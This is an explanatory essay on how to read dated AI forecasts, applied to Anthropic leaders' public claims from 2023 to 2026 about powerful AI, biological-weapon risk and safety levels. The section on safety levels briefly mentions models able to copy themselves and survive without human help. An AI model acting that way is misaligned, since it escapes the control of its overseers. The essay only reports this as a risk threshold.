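# Anthropic executives' dated claims about when powerful AI will arrive, 2023 to 2026

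## How to read a dated claim about AI

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the Claude language models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with colleagues who had also left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The co-founders include his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, the physicist Jared Kaplan, the former journalist Jack Clark and the engineer Benjamin Mann. Since 2023, Dario Amodei and several other co-founders have said in public when they think AI will match or pass the best human experts. Because their own company is trying to build this AI, they have information outsiders lack, but they also have a reason to favor early dates, since the prospect attracts investors.

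A dated claim about AI has four parts: what will arrive, by when, the hedge, and the probability. One complete example is "if chip supply holds up, there is a 70% chance of AI that can do any office job by the end of 2030", where the hedge is the condition about chip supply. Few real claims include all four parts. Speakers usually leave out the probability, so the audience has to guess it from a hedge such as "could" or "expect", and can't do that if a headline writer cuts the hedge.

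### What is supposed to arrive

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about how AI might turn out well, described what he calls "powerful AI". One system must have all six of these properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
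2. It has every means of working that a person at a computer has, including text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, and it uses them with more skill than the most capable people in the world.
3. It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finishes them by itself, asking questions when it needs to, as a smart employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
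5. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies of it, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow equipment or software may hold it back.
6. The copies can work separately on unrelated tasks or together, as human colleagues do.

Amodei's short name for all this is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The definition is more exact than most, but it has weaknesses. "Most relevant fields" allows the system to be weak in some fields but does not specify how many. The standard also changes from a Nobel Prize winner in the first property to the most capable humans alive in the second, which covers everything a person can do through a screen, including making videos and giving directions to other people. The fifth property depends on chips as much as on intelligence. Amodei noted that millions of copies matched the computing clusters projected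 for about 2027, so a model that met every other condition in 2026 might still have fallen short for lack of hardware.

Anthropic's wording is looser than Amodei's. In a March 2025 submission to the White House science office, Anthropic (2025) required only abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners. It listed four properties and kept the phrase about the country of geniuses, but left out the millions of copies and the speed. A model that only matched a Nobel Prize winner would meet Anthropic's definition but not Amodei's.

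Neither version means the same as "human-level AI" or AGI (artificial general intelligence), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most mental work. Amodei writes that he dislikes the term AGI. If a system did everything an ordinary office worker does, one copy at a time and at a human pace, many people would call it human-level AI and some would call it AGI, but it would fall far short of powerful AI. Powerful AI, in turn, may be poor in a minority of fields, so someone who thinks AGI must cover everything a human mind can do might not call it AGI. A news report that turns "powerful AI by 2027" into "AGI by 2027" has therefore changed the claim. So has a critic who tightens the definition, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt later did for his test of the early-2027 date.

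### Earliest, median and latest dates

A careful forecaster spreads her probability over many years instead of choosing one date. Her median date is the one by which she thinks powerful AI is as likely as not to have arrived. Her earliest date is when the chance that it has arrived stops being negligible, say 5% or 10%, and her latest date is when that chance reaches 90% or 95%. If she thinks there is a 15% chance that powerful AI will never arrive, she has no latest date, because the chance that it has arrived can't exceed 85%. These thresholds are conventions, and people who say "as early as" rarely mention which one they are using.

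Suppose a forecaster, Vera, says at the start of 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", words that also appear in Amodei's essay. Her sentence would be true to what she believes whether she gives arrival by the end of 2026 a 5% chance or a 50% chance. But at 5% she would be very surprised to see powerful AI in 2026, while at 50% she ought to be preparing for it.

The two beliefs make different predictions. If 2026 ends without powerful AI, an outcome with probability 0.95 on the first belief and 0.50 on the second, the evidence favours the first by 1.9 to 1. If powerful AI does arrive by then, the evidence favours the second by 10 to 1. But Vera's sentence is consistent with both beliefs, so neither outcome counts against it. It would have been false only if she had privately ruled 2026 out.

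The claim "I think it will probably be here by the end of 2026" is riskier and more useful. Even then, one missed date proves little, because an event with a 60% chance fails to happen four times in ten.

### How people use and hear the words

In 1951 Sherman Kent, who worked on the CIA's national estimates, found that people read a forecast without a number very differently. His office had written that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds he had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour, which jolted the man, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members who had agreed on the wording what odds each had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*.

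Kent and a colleague drew up a scale on which "almost certain" stood for about 93%, "probable" for about 75%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for about 30% and "almost certainly not" for about 7%, each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. He kept "possible" off the scale and reserved it for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. He listed "could" as a synonym for "possible", and he wanted "we expect" in the "probable" bracket. By Kent's rules, a speaker who moves from "it could come" to "we expect it" has gone from giving no odds to giving odds of about 75%. Kent also noticed that "could" sometimes reports a capability, as in "the Soviets could develop" a certain radar, and the word is ambiguous in the same way when an AI executive uses it.

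That was how Kent thought analysts should write. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what probability they took each word to mean, in steps of ten percentage points. He counted a word as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. Among the analysts, "will" met that threshold, with 100% as the most common answer and 91% of answers within 10 points of it. "Expect" and "could" did not. The most common answer for "expect" was 80%, with 64% of answers within 10 points, and for "could" it was 50%, with 60% within 10 points. Some of the 50% answers for "could" may not have meant an even chance, because Wark recorded a range as its average. An analyst who thought "could" covered everything from 10% to 90% was recorded as answering 50%.

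People still disagree about how likely such phrases make an event sound. More than 5,000 people have taken an online quiz by Adam Kucharski that asked them to put numbers on the phrases and to say which of two was stronger. They split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" is likelier, Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. Their numbers varied most for "realistic possibility", which is similar to the phrase that had embarrassed Kent.

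The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses a published scale for probability terms. In its reports "very likely" means more than 90% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por tested whether such a scale helps readers in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009). They gave 223 volunteers thirteen sentences based on the 2007 report and asked what probability each was meant to convey. One group got no help, another could open the panel's table with a click, and two more saw a numerical range beside each term, either the panel's own or a narrower one.

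Without numbers in the sentence, the median reading of "very likely" was 86%, and a quarter of readers put it below 70%. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the official ceiling. Putting numbers beside the words moved these medians to 90% and 17%. The table alone helped only a little. Budescu later ran a version in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the same pattern in every sample, with people reading the panel's terms as closer to 50% than the panel meant. If people interpret AI forecasts the same way, they will hear less difference between a high-probability forecast and a low-probability one than the speakers intended.

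A smaller result from the 2009 experiment is relevant to the "country of geniuses". Readers took "likely" to mean a higher probability when it described something vague, the "most extreme hot nights", than when it described a precise rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues caution that the two sentences differed in other ways, such as how serious the event was. They still advised defining the event before attaching a probability to it, because two people who disagree about a forecast may only be picturing different events.

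The research closest to "could come as early as" is about how people use "can". In four experiments, Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, showed people how a product varied and had them complete sentences about it. For example, when laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours and that it *can* last 3.5. They used "can" for the top of the range, although very few batteries lasted that long. In a fifth experiment, however, people took "can" to imply a probable outcome.

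The same person may call an unlikely outcome "possible" and then overestimate its likelihood. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes an earlier study in which participants looked at a range of sea-level projections and chose 45 cm as a "possible" rise, which had a frequency of 10%. When asked afterwards how likely that rise was, they said 50%. *It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle, 2018) found the effect with "could" and "may" as well as "can", in Norwegian and in English.

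In claims about when AI will arrive, the extreme value is the earliest date. Løhre and Teigen (2014), in *How Fast Can You (possibly) Do It*, found that a statement about how long a task will possibly take suggests a long time, while a statement about how fast someone can possibly do it suggests a short one. "As early as" is a statement of the second kind. A speaker who thinks the chance is 5% or 10% can therefore sincerely say "it could come as early as 2026" and leave an audience thinking the odds are even.

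These experiments were about batteries, shrinking jeans and sea levels, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to AI. In *Verbal Probabilities* (Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova, 2014), people in the role of hearers partly allowed for speakers' habit of naming the top of the range. The pull towards extremes comes from particular words that speakers choose, such as "could" and "as early as". People left to themselves tend to predict the middle. When Juanchich and her colleagues let 114 British adults choose both the probability phrase and the outcome, only about 15% of the usable sentences named an extreme value.

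### Implied dates and the slide rate

Many claims about when powerful AI will arrive give a time span, such as "two to three years" or "within five years", rather than a date. Comparing them requires converting each span to a calendar date.

Implied date = day of the statement + horizon

The horizon is how far ahead the speaker places the arrival of powerful AI. If Vera says on 1 January 2024 that she expects powerful AI in three to five years, the implied dates run from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2029, and the midpoint is 1 January 2028. When a speaker names a calendar period instead, the midpoint is the middle of that period, so the midpoint for "in 2026" is the start of July 2026.

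The second formula measures what happens when she restates the claim.

Slide rate = change in the implied midpoint ÷ time between the two statements

Suppose Vera speaks again on 1 January 2026, two years later.

| Vera's new horizon | New implied midpoint | Change | Slide rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to three years | January 2028 | none | 0 |
| Two to four years | January 2029 | 1 year | 0.5 |
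| Three to five years | January 2030 | 2 years | 1 |
| Four to six years | January 2031 | 3 years | 1.5 |

A rate of 0 means the predicted date has not changed. A rate of 1 means the date moves a year later for every year that passes, so arrival stays equally far away. Above 1, arrival gets further away over time, and a negative rate means the predicted date has moved earlier.

A forecast can slide even when the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose Vera thinks that powerful AI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year. Her median is a little over three years away, and after a year without arrival it is still a little over three years away. Her slide rate is 1, although she has not changed her mind about anything. Suppose instead that she is sure it will arrive within six years and thinks every moment in that period is equally likely. Her median starts three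 years away. After two years without arrival, four years remain, so her median is now two years away. That is one year later than her original date, which makes the slide rate 0.5. Time without arrival pushes a median later unless the forecaster never expected arrival so soon. If her date stays the same as the years pass, she may have seen encouraging news, or she may just not have updated.

The formula can also mislead if the two statements are of different kinds. For example, Vera might believe throughout that 2026 is her earliest date and 2028 is her median. If she mentions the earliest date in January 2024 and the median in January 2026, the midpoints are two years apart, and so are the statements. The slide rate is then 1, even though her forecast hasn't changed. Both statements have to be earliest dates, or both have to be medians.

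The time horizons are also rough. When Wark asked what "next few years" meant, 19% of respondents chose two to three years, 30% chose two to four and 34% chose two to five. Even when a speaker gives a range in figures, its width indicates little about their confidence. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes software developers who estimated how long their work would take and gave equally wide ranges whether the instructions called for 90%, 75% or 50% certainty. People also like round numbers and repeat themselves. Anyone who says "three to five years" in March and again in May has a slide rate of exactly 1, so the measure is informative only when the claims are far enough apart for the speaker to have had a reason to change the number.

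## 2023: "two to three years"

Anthropic and Amodei made several dated claims in 2023. Three of them have almost the same horizon, two to three years, but they are about different things. None of them is about powerful AI, a term Amodei didn't define until October 2024.

| Date of statement | What would arrive | Hedge | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2023 | Broadly human-level AI | "greater than 10% likelihood" | By March 2033 |
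| Reported April 2023 | A lead that no competitor can close | "We believe" | After the models of 2025 and 2026 |
| 25 July 2023 | Extraordinary insights across science and engineering, with AI's help | "may" | July 2025 to July 2026 |
| 25 July 2023 | AI that can supply every missing step in making a biological weapon | "substantial risk", if there are no guardrails | July 2025 to July 2026 |
| August 2023 | AI that seems like a well-educated person for an hour | "could" | August 2025 to August 2026 |

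### What Anthropic told the public and investors

The most cautious of these claims comes from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on why the company exists. Anthropic thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, and that this could start "perhaps in the coming decade". In a footnote, it put the likelihood of broadly human-level AI within ten years at "greater than 10%".

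Anthropic based the estimate on the amount of computation used to train models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had taken about 250 times more computation to train than its GPT-2. Anthropic guessed that the best models of 2023 had taken about 50 times more than GPT-3, and it expected a further increase of about 1,000 times over the next five years, or roughly fourfold a year. It combined this forecast with the "scaling laws", which relate the computation and data used to train a model to how well the model predicts text. If these held, the next jump in ability would be much bigger than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and many of the staff felt it could bring human-level performance on most tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that this last step was intuition, and the staff disagreed about it most. The estimate also left out better algorithms, which would bring the date closer.

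"Greater than 10%" is only a lower bound, so Anthropic's actual estimate could have been 11% or 90%. Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic admitted that its whole picture of rapid progress might be wrong and that working on AI might have biased its judgment, but said it leaned towards thinking the picture was right. That picture had no deadline, so readers can't convert this leaning into a probability for the decade, which runs until 2033.

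In December 2023, Kaplan (2023) repeated the sentence to senators in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, including "perhaps in the coming decade". Nine months had passed, so the end of that decade was also nine months later, a slide rate of 1. Kaplan was reusing the company's standard wording, so this is weak evidence about whether anyone had changed their mind.

Anthropic made bolder claims to investors. In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch and the technology newsletter Newcomer obtained the pitch deck for a funding round. Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years, according to the TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. It planned to build a model with the working name "Claude-Next", ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day, and expected to spend a billion dollars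 on it over 18 months, or until about October 2024. In passages TechCrunch quoted, Anthropic wrote that these models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" and that the companies behind the strongest 2025/26 models "will be too far ahead" for rivals to overtake them in "subsequent cycles".

Only the second line, which is about competition, gives a date, so the two lines don't show that Anthropic expected AI to automate much of the economy by 2026. The second line is also worded more confidently, with "We believe" and "will" where the first has "could". An investor who accepts the second line has a reason to put money in before 2026, so Anthropic's interest in an early date is more direct here than anywhere else in its 2023 statements.

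The lead over competitors can't be checked yet, because the "subsequent cycles" are the models that come after those of 2026. The promise about Claude-Next is hard to check because "10 times more capable" has no unit. TechCrunch reported that training would take on the order of 10^25 operations and described this as several orders of magnitude beyond the biggest existing models. But a few months later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, mentioned outside estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, took about the same number of operations. If those estimates were right, most of the tenfold gain would have had to come from something other than more computation.

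### Biological weapons

On 25 July 2023, Amodei testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) sorts the risks of AI by when they would arrive. Amodei wrote that bias and misinformation were already present. In two to three years, he wrote, AI might become so much better at science and engineering that people could use it to cause large-scale destruction. He added that AI that acts on its own might threaten humanity as a whole at some later time, which he did not specify.

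He asked the senators to concentrate on the two-to-three-year risks, above all in biology. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to test whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon. Some steps require expertise that a person can't get from Google or a textbook, and the models of 2023 could supply part of it, "incompletely and unreliably". He wrote that extrapolating to the systems "we expect to see in 2-3 years" suggested "a substantial risk" that AI could supply "all the missing pieces" if "appropriate guardrails and mitigations" were not in place.

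A week later he told Patel that much of the missing knowledge is practical, such as working out why a laboratory procedure has failed. Models usually couldn't help with the key steps, and when they could, they sometimes made things up, which he called "the thing that's keeping us safe".

The horizon came from extrapolation. In the written testimony Amodei said that the "power or intelligence" of an AI system is roughly the product of three quantities:

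- the number of chips that train it, which was growing 2 to 5 times a year
- the speed of those chips, which was doubling every one to two years
- the effectiveness of the training algorithms, which was doubling about every year

He did not calculate the product himself. It grows by a factor of about 5.7 a year (2 × 1.4 × 2) at the slow end and 20 a year (5 × 2 × 2) at the fast end.

| Time from July 2023 | Slow end | Fast end |
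|---|---|---|
| Two years | 32 times | 400 times |
| Three years | about 180 times | 8,000 times |

Even the slow end is a lot of growth, so the formula is a good reason to expect much better models, but a weaker reason to expect any particular skill by a particular year. Amodei made this point in the Patel interview. He said that how well a model predicts text improves so regularly with scale that researchers can sometimes forecast it to several significant figures, but that specific abilities, such as arithmetic, may appear abruptly and are "actually very hard to predict". He compared predicting them to predicting the weather on a particular day. Helping to make a biological weapon takes specific abilities, and for those he relied on a comparison of newer models with older ones, which he said showed a clear trend. The senators got only a coarse summary of that research and an offer of private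 briefings.

Amodei changed his hedge several times in about a week. In his spoken statement, which Hendrix (2023) published in *Transcript*, he repeated the line about a substantial risk but dropped the condition about guardrails. Later in the hearing he said the biological risks "are likely to come in two to three years". When Senator Josh Hawley asked what Congress should do first, Amodei said it should act fast and aim for 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

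Patel then reminded him that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, a decision that looked laughable by 2023. Amodei replied that researchers now had far more evidence, but he softened the claim: "I wouldn't say it's 100%. It could be 50-50." If "likely" means what Kent meant by "probable", Amodei had lowered his estimate from about 75% to about 50% in a week. The 50-50 figure is the only numerical probability he gave for any of his two-to-three-year claims in the testimony or the interview.

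Other people shortened the claim further. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened it by saying that "a number of you have put the timeline at 2 years", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported that Amodei feared such weapons "in as little as two years". The article's sentence kept his "could" but gave only the near end of his range and left out the guardrails.

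Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) says Amodei warned that AI was much closer than anticipated to "overtaking human intelligence". This is closer to Bengio's statement to the senators that human-level AI might be a few years or decades away, not centuries. When Blumenthal suggested that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", Amodei answered that the biological risks were two to three years off and that the risks from "truly autonomous models" were further away, though perhaps not by much.

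The implied dates for the biology claim run from July 2025 to July 2026. Anthropic ties its precautions to a scale of AI Safety Levels. In March 2025, Amodei's interviewer in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* placed the company at level two. On 22 May 2025, two months before the earliest of these dates, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level-three (ASL-3) safeguards, which are for models that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon or something similar.

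Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was such a model, but said it could no longer rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. In one of its tests, people who drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Later that year, Anthropic used ASL-3 again for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, also without definitive evidence that the danger was real.

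Amodei's claim was well timed as a warning, because two leading companies could no longer dismiss the risk at about the time he had named. Whether AI could fill in all the missing pieces is much less certain. Someone with a better plan on paper would still have to build the weapon, and written tests are a poor measure of the practical laboratory knowledge Amodei had described.

Amodei's claim is harder to check because it depended on whether developers added guardrails, and Anthropic and OpenAI did. The claim therefore applies most directly to models that anyone can download. He told the senators that a developer who releases such a model can no longer moderate how people use it or cut off those who misuse it.

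The written testimony also contained a broader forecast that got less attention. Amodei wrote that in two to three years AI "may facilitate extraordinary insights in broad swaths of many science and engineering disciplines". His next sentence dropped the "may" and began "This will cause a revolution". A week later he agreed with Patel that models had made no big scientific discoveries so far, and attributed this partly to their level of skill. By July 2026 AI had contributed to new results, most visibly in mathematics. But Amodei had not named the disciplines or given an example of an extraordinary insight, so people can reasonably disagree about whether this forecast came true.

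### A "generally well educated human"

In the interview, published in August 2023, Patel asked when Amodei expected "something kind of human level". Amodei said it depended on the threshold. He dated only one, the point at which someone who talks to the model "for an hour or so" finds it "basically like a generally well educated human". "I think that could happen in two or three years," he said.

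He thought the main thing that could prevent it was a deliberate slowdown for safety by a company, the whole industry or the government. He did not expect money or logistics to be the obstacle. No industry-wide slowdown came in the next three years, so this condition would not excuse the prediction if it turned out to be wrong.

His reasons were again about scale. He expected spending on the largest models to rise about 100-fold, and chips and algorithms to improve as well. He saw no area in which models were failing to make progress. Mathematics and programming had been exceptions, but the models of 2023 had begun to learn both. Models still lost track of what they were doing on long tasks. He thought reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, would fix that without much extra computation.

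Patel asked what could go wrong. Amodei said developers might run out of data or computation, though he wouldn't bet on either. He said the design of the models might also be wrong, or predicting the next word might be the wrong way to train them, because the few words that matter most in a hard program could get lost among all the others. He thought it very unlikely that the scaling laws would simply stop, but also said, "We could hit a wall tomorrow." He acknowledged that gains in predicting text were already getting smaller, but said the last small gains might matter most, since they could be the difference between a physics paper by Einstein and one by another physicist.

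Amodei said that AI at this level might not threaten humanity's existence, be able to take over most AI research, or seriously change the economy. Patel was puzzled about why a model that could pass for an educated person couldn't do an educated person's job.

Amodei had two answers. The first was that an assistant who is better than the average person at everything may still not speed up AI research much, because the research depends heavily on perhaps a thousand people who are the best at it. The second was that even a very clever chatbot takes time to adopt. It may in principle be able to do everything a company's customer service system does, but the company still has to fit it into the way its staff work.

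He didn't expect a long delay. Earlier in the conversation he had said he suspected the various thresholds "will all come within a few years", and he expected AI to do most of the work eventually. But he gave no dates for the higher thresholds and called the period after the first one "a little murky". That makes the August 2023 claim a poor baseline for measuring whether his later dates slid, since a generally educated person is a much lower bar than the Nobel Prize winners in his definition of powerful AI.

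Whether models met even the lower bar depends on how one reads it. Patel took it as a version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran such a test and published the results in March 2025. Judges chatted by text with a person and a model at the same time, and picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular sort of person. But the chats lasted five minutes, and Amodei had said an hour, which gives a judge far more chances to notice something odd.

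Amodei said a chatbot would be "basically like" an educated person to talk to, not that nobody would be able to tell the difference. A chatbot can fit that description and still give itself away by knowing too much or answering too fast. On this looser reading the claim came true, probably by the earlier of the two implied dates. Patel thought in 2026 that it had been basically accurate, according to the commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

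Amodei finished his answer by describing an AI that "kind of sounds like a reasonably generally educated human across the board", which he called a "base technical capability". On a more demanding reading, "across the board" means everything an educated person can do with their mind, and models had not clearly reached that level by August 2026. An educated person in the second month of a new job remembers what they learned in the first. Amodei had said in 2023 that chatbots lacked this kind of accumulated experience, and in February 2026 he and Patel were still discussing whether AI needed to be able to learn on the job.

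The looser reading fits Amodei's words better, because he said "sounds like", proposed a conversation as the test and kept economic usefulness separate. It also fits later events, since models were passing for people in short chats by early 2025 and he was still saying a year later that AGI had not arrived. He deserves some credit for the date, though less than if he had said "will", because "could happen in two or three years" would have been consistent with almost any outcome. In February 2026, he told Patel that the technology had advanced "about as I expected it to go", give or take a year or two, which is a wide margin for forecasts of two to three years.

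## 2024: the date becomes 2026 or 2027

In 2023 Amodei mostly gave his forecasts as spans of time. In 2024 he began to name calendar years, which stay the same when he repeats them, so it is easier to tell whether he has changed his mind.

The AI he was forecasting also became more capable. In August 2023 he forecast an AI that would seem like a well-educated person for an hour, but by October 2024 he was forecasting powerful AI, which has to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

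### Year ranges for the safety levels

Dario Amodei first gave calendar years in an interview with the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein, published on 12 April 2024 as *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. In his introduction, Klein wrote that people who build AI kept telling him that scenarios he would have taken for distant science fiction were about two years away.

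The dates Amodei gave Klein were for Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic introduced the levels in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling models as they become more dangerous. Anthropic modeled the levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, so a higher level requires stricter precautions.

| Level | Models at this level, as of September 2023 | Amodei's date in April 2024 |
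|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | Already passed |
| ASL-2 | Show early signs of dangerous abilities, but are too unreliable or add too little to a search engine | The models of the day |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can act on their own at a low level | 2024 or 2025 |
| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | 2025 to 2028 |

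Klein asked Amodei to guess how far away the next two levels were. Amodei said that ASL-3 "could easily happen this year or next year" and that ASL-4 "could happen anywhere from 2025 to 2028". He described ASL-4 models as able to greatly strengthen a state's military, or as close to being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.

In November 2024 Amodei said he "would not be surprised at all" to reach ASL-3 in 2025 and would be very surprised if it took until 2030. Anthropic did first apply ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, to Claude Opus 4 in May, as a precaution.

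The ASL-4 date is much harder to check because Anthropic had not defined the level. In September 2023 it left ASL-4 undefined because it was "too far from present systems", and the policy still had no definition seven months later, when Amodei said ASL-4 could arrive the following year. Anthropic had also promised to write the ASL-4 safeguards before it reached ASL-3, but Amodei said in November 2024 that the policy was to leave ASL-4 unspecified until ASL-3 had arrived. When Opus 4 came out, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a journalist's report in Obsolete, argued that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

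Anthropic then substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Amodei's range runs to the end of 2028, but anyone checking it will have to decide what he meant by ASL-4.

The technology site Futurism claimed in its headline about the interview that models could "replicate and survive in the wild" by the next year. This Week Health's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able* reproduces the headline. The next year, 2025, was the first in Amodei's range of 2025 to 2028. If he had thought every year in the range equally likely, he would have given 2025 a one in four chance, and less if he also thought ASL-4 might come after 2028.

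### "As early as 2026"

*Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, contains a forecast that people quote. Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but he added that it might also take "much longer".

This claim gives an earliest date but no upper limit or median. Amodei didn't argue for 2026 in the essay either. He said the question of when, or whether, powerful AI will arrive could fill a separate essay, and he asked readers to assume that powerful AI "will come reasonably soon".

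Most of the essay is about what happens after powerful AI arrives, and its forecast is timed from that arrival. Amodei predicted that biology and medicine would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The results he listed included the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, the elimination of most cancer, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

The tenfold speed-up comes from a guess about how biology advances. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as gene editing, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, and many are made years after they became possible. He therefore thought many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as fast. He was very skeptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year,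 because cells and animals grow at their own pace and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

A reader can accept Amodei's forecast of when powerful AI will arrive and reject his medical forecast, or the reverse. By Amodei's account, the economist Tyler Cowen also expected radical change from AI but thought it would take 50 or 100 years. The medical forecast is for five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so an arrival in 2030 would put the results between 2035 and 2040 without making that forecast wrong.

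The essay combines the two timelines in one passage, which gives its best clue to how likely Amodei thought 2026 was. He invited readers to imagine all the medical advances happening "7-12 years from now", which he said "would be in line with an aggressive AI timeline". Subtracting the 5 to 10 years of medical progress leaves two years, so this timeline has powerful AI arriving around October 2026. Amodei may have meant that it was aggressive by other people's standards, but a forecaster is more likely to use "aggressive" for an early date than for a median.

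*Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*, from the German AI news site The Decoder, reported the sentence fairly. The full headline included the caveat that AGI "could take much longer", so people who read only the headline saw both halves of the claim. But the headline replaced "powerful AI" with "AGI", while the article referred more carefully to systems "which some might call 'AGI'".

The Decoder concluded that Amodei was effectively admitting he had no clear timeline. That reading is reasonable, since "as early as 2026" and "much longer" together allow almost any date. The Decoder also noted that Anthropic was looking for investors at the time and suggested that the essay's timing might not be a coincidence.

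### Extending the curve

A month later, Amodei explained where the date came from in an interview that the podcaster Lex Fridman published on 11 November 2024. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* shows that when Fridman asked for numbers, Amodei said he was "not at all confident". He predicted that if he named 2026 or 2027, people on Twitter would cut his caveats and repeat the years as though he were certain.

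He argued that models had been at the level of a high school student two years before and at undergraduate level the previous year, and were now "starting to get to PhD level". They still lacked some ways of working, but developers were adding those, and Claude had recently learned to operate a computer through its screen. He said that "if you just eyeball the rate" of improvement, "it does make you think that we'll get there by 2026 or 2027."

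He called this method "totally unscientific" and said he did not fully believe the straight line. He thought powerful AI could arrive on schedule but that a "mild delay" was most likely, and he didn't know how long it would be. He also said there were "still worlds where it doesn't happen in a hundred years", though he thought there were fewer and fewer of them.

In November 2024, Amodei thought powerful AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027 if nothing went wrong. He also thought something probably would go wrong, at least to a small extent, so his best guess was later. If a mild delay means a year or two, it was around 2028 or 2029.

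Another answer in the interview is weak evidence that Amodei's median date was later. When Fridman asked about programming, Amodei said that over the next "2, 3, 4 years" he expected people to "continue to have a huge role" and programming to survive as a job. Powerful AI would be better than any programmer and would exist in millions of copies, so if he had expected it in 2026, he would also have had to expect employers to be slow to use it. He did expect slow adoption, so his answer is consistent with a 2026 date.

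Amodei had predicted that people would crop his remarks, and Fridman did so in the podcast itself. He opened the episode with a clip of Amodei's extrapolation to 2026 or 2027. The clip includes the hundred-year remark but leaves out "totally unscientific", the list of things that could go wrong, and the mild delay Amodei expected. The next day, Averbook posted a Twitter thread offering to save people five hours of listening. Averbook announced "Superintelligent AI by 2026-2027", called this a conservative estimate, and said that internal data pointed to an even earlier date. Amodei had said that a later date was most likely.

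### How much the curve can show

The extrapolation assumes that school and university levels are evenly spaced steps, that the models had reached those levels, and that whatever was driving progress would continue.

Amodei's three levels are a year apart, but they don't establish how many steps separate a new PhD from a Nobel Prize winner or how long each step will take. At one step a year, powerful AI arrives in 2025 if there is one step, 2026 if there are two, and 2027 if there are three. The last steps may also be harder than the earlier ones, since most people with a PhD never do work that could win a Nobel Prize. If there are two steps and each takes 50% longer than the one before, they take 18 months and 27 months. Counting from November 2024, powerful AI then arrives in August 2028 instead of November 2026.

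The levels are loose, and Amodei conceded that people could "quibble" about which tasks they applied to. A model that answers a physics question as well as a PhD student may still be unable to do the three-year research project that the student must complete. The sequence mostly measures intelligence, the first property in his definition of powerful AI. It is a poor measure of the third, working alone for days or weeks, which can improve more slowly.

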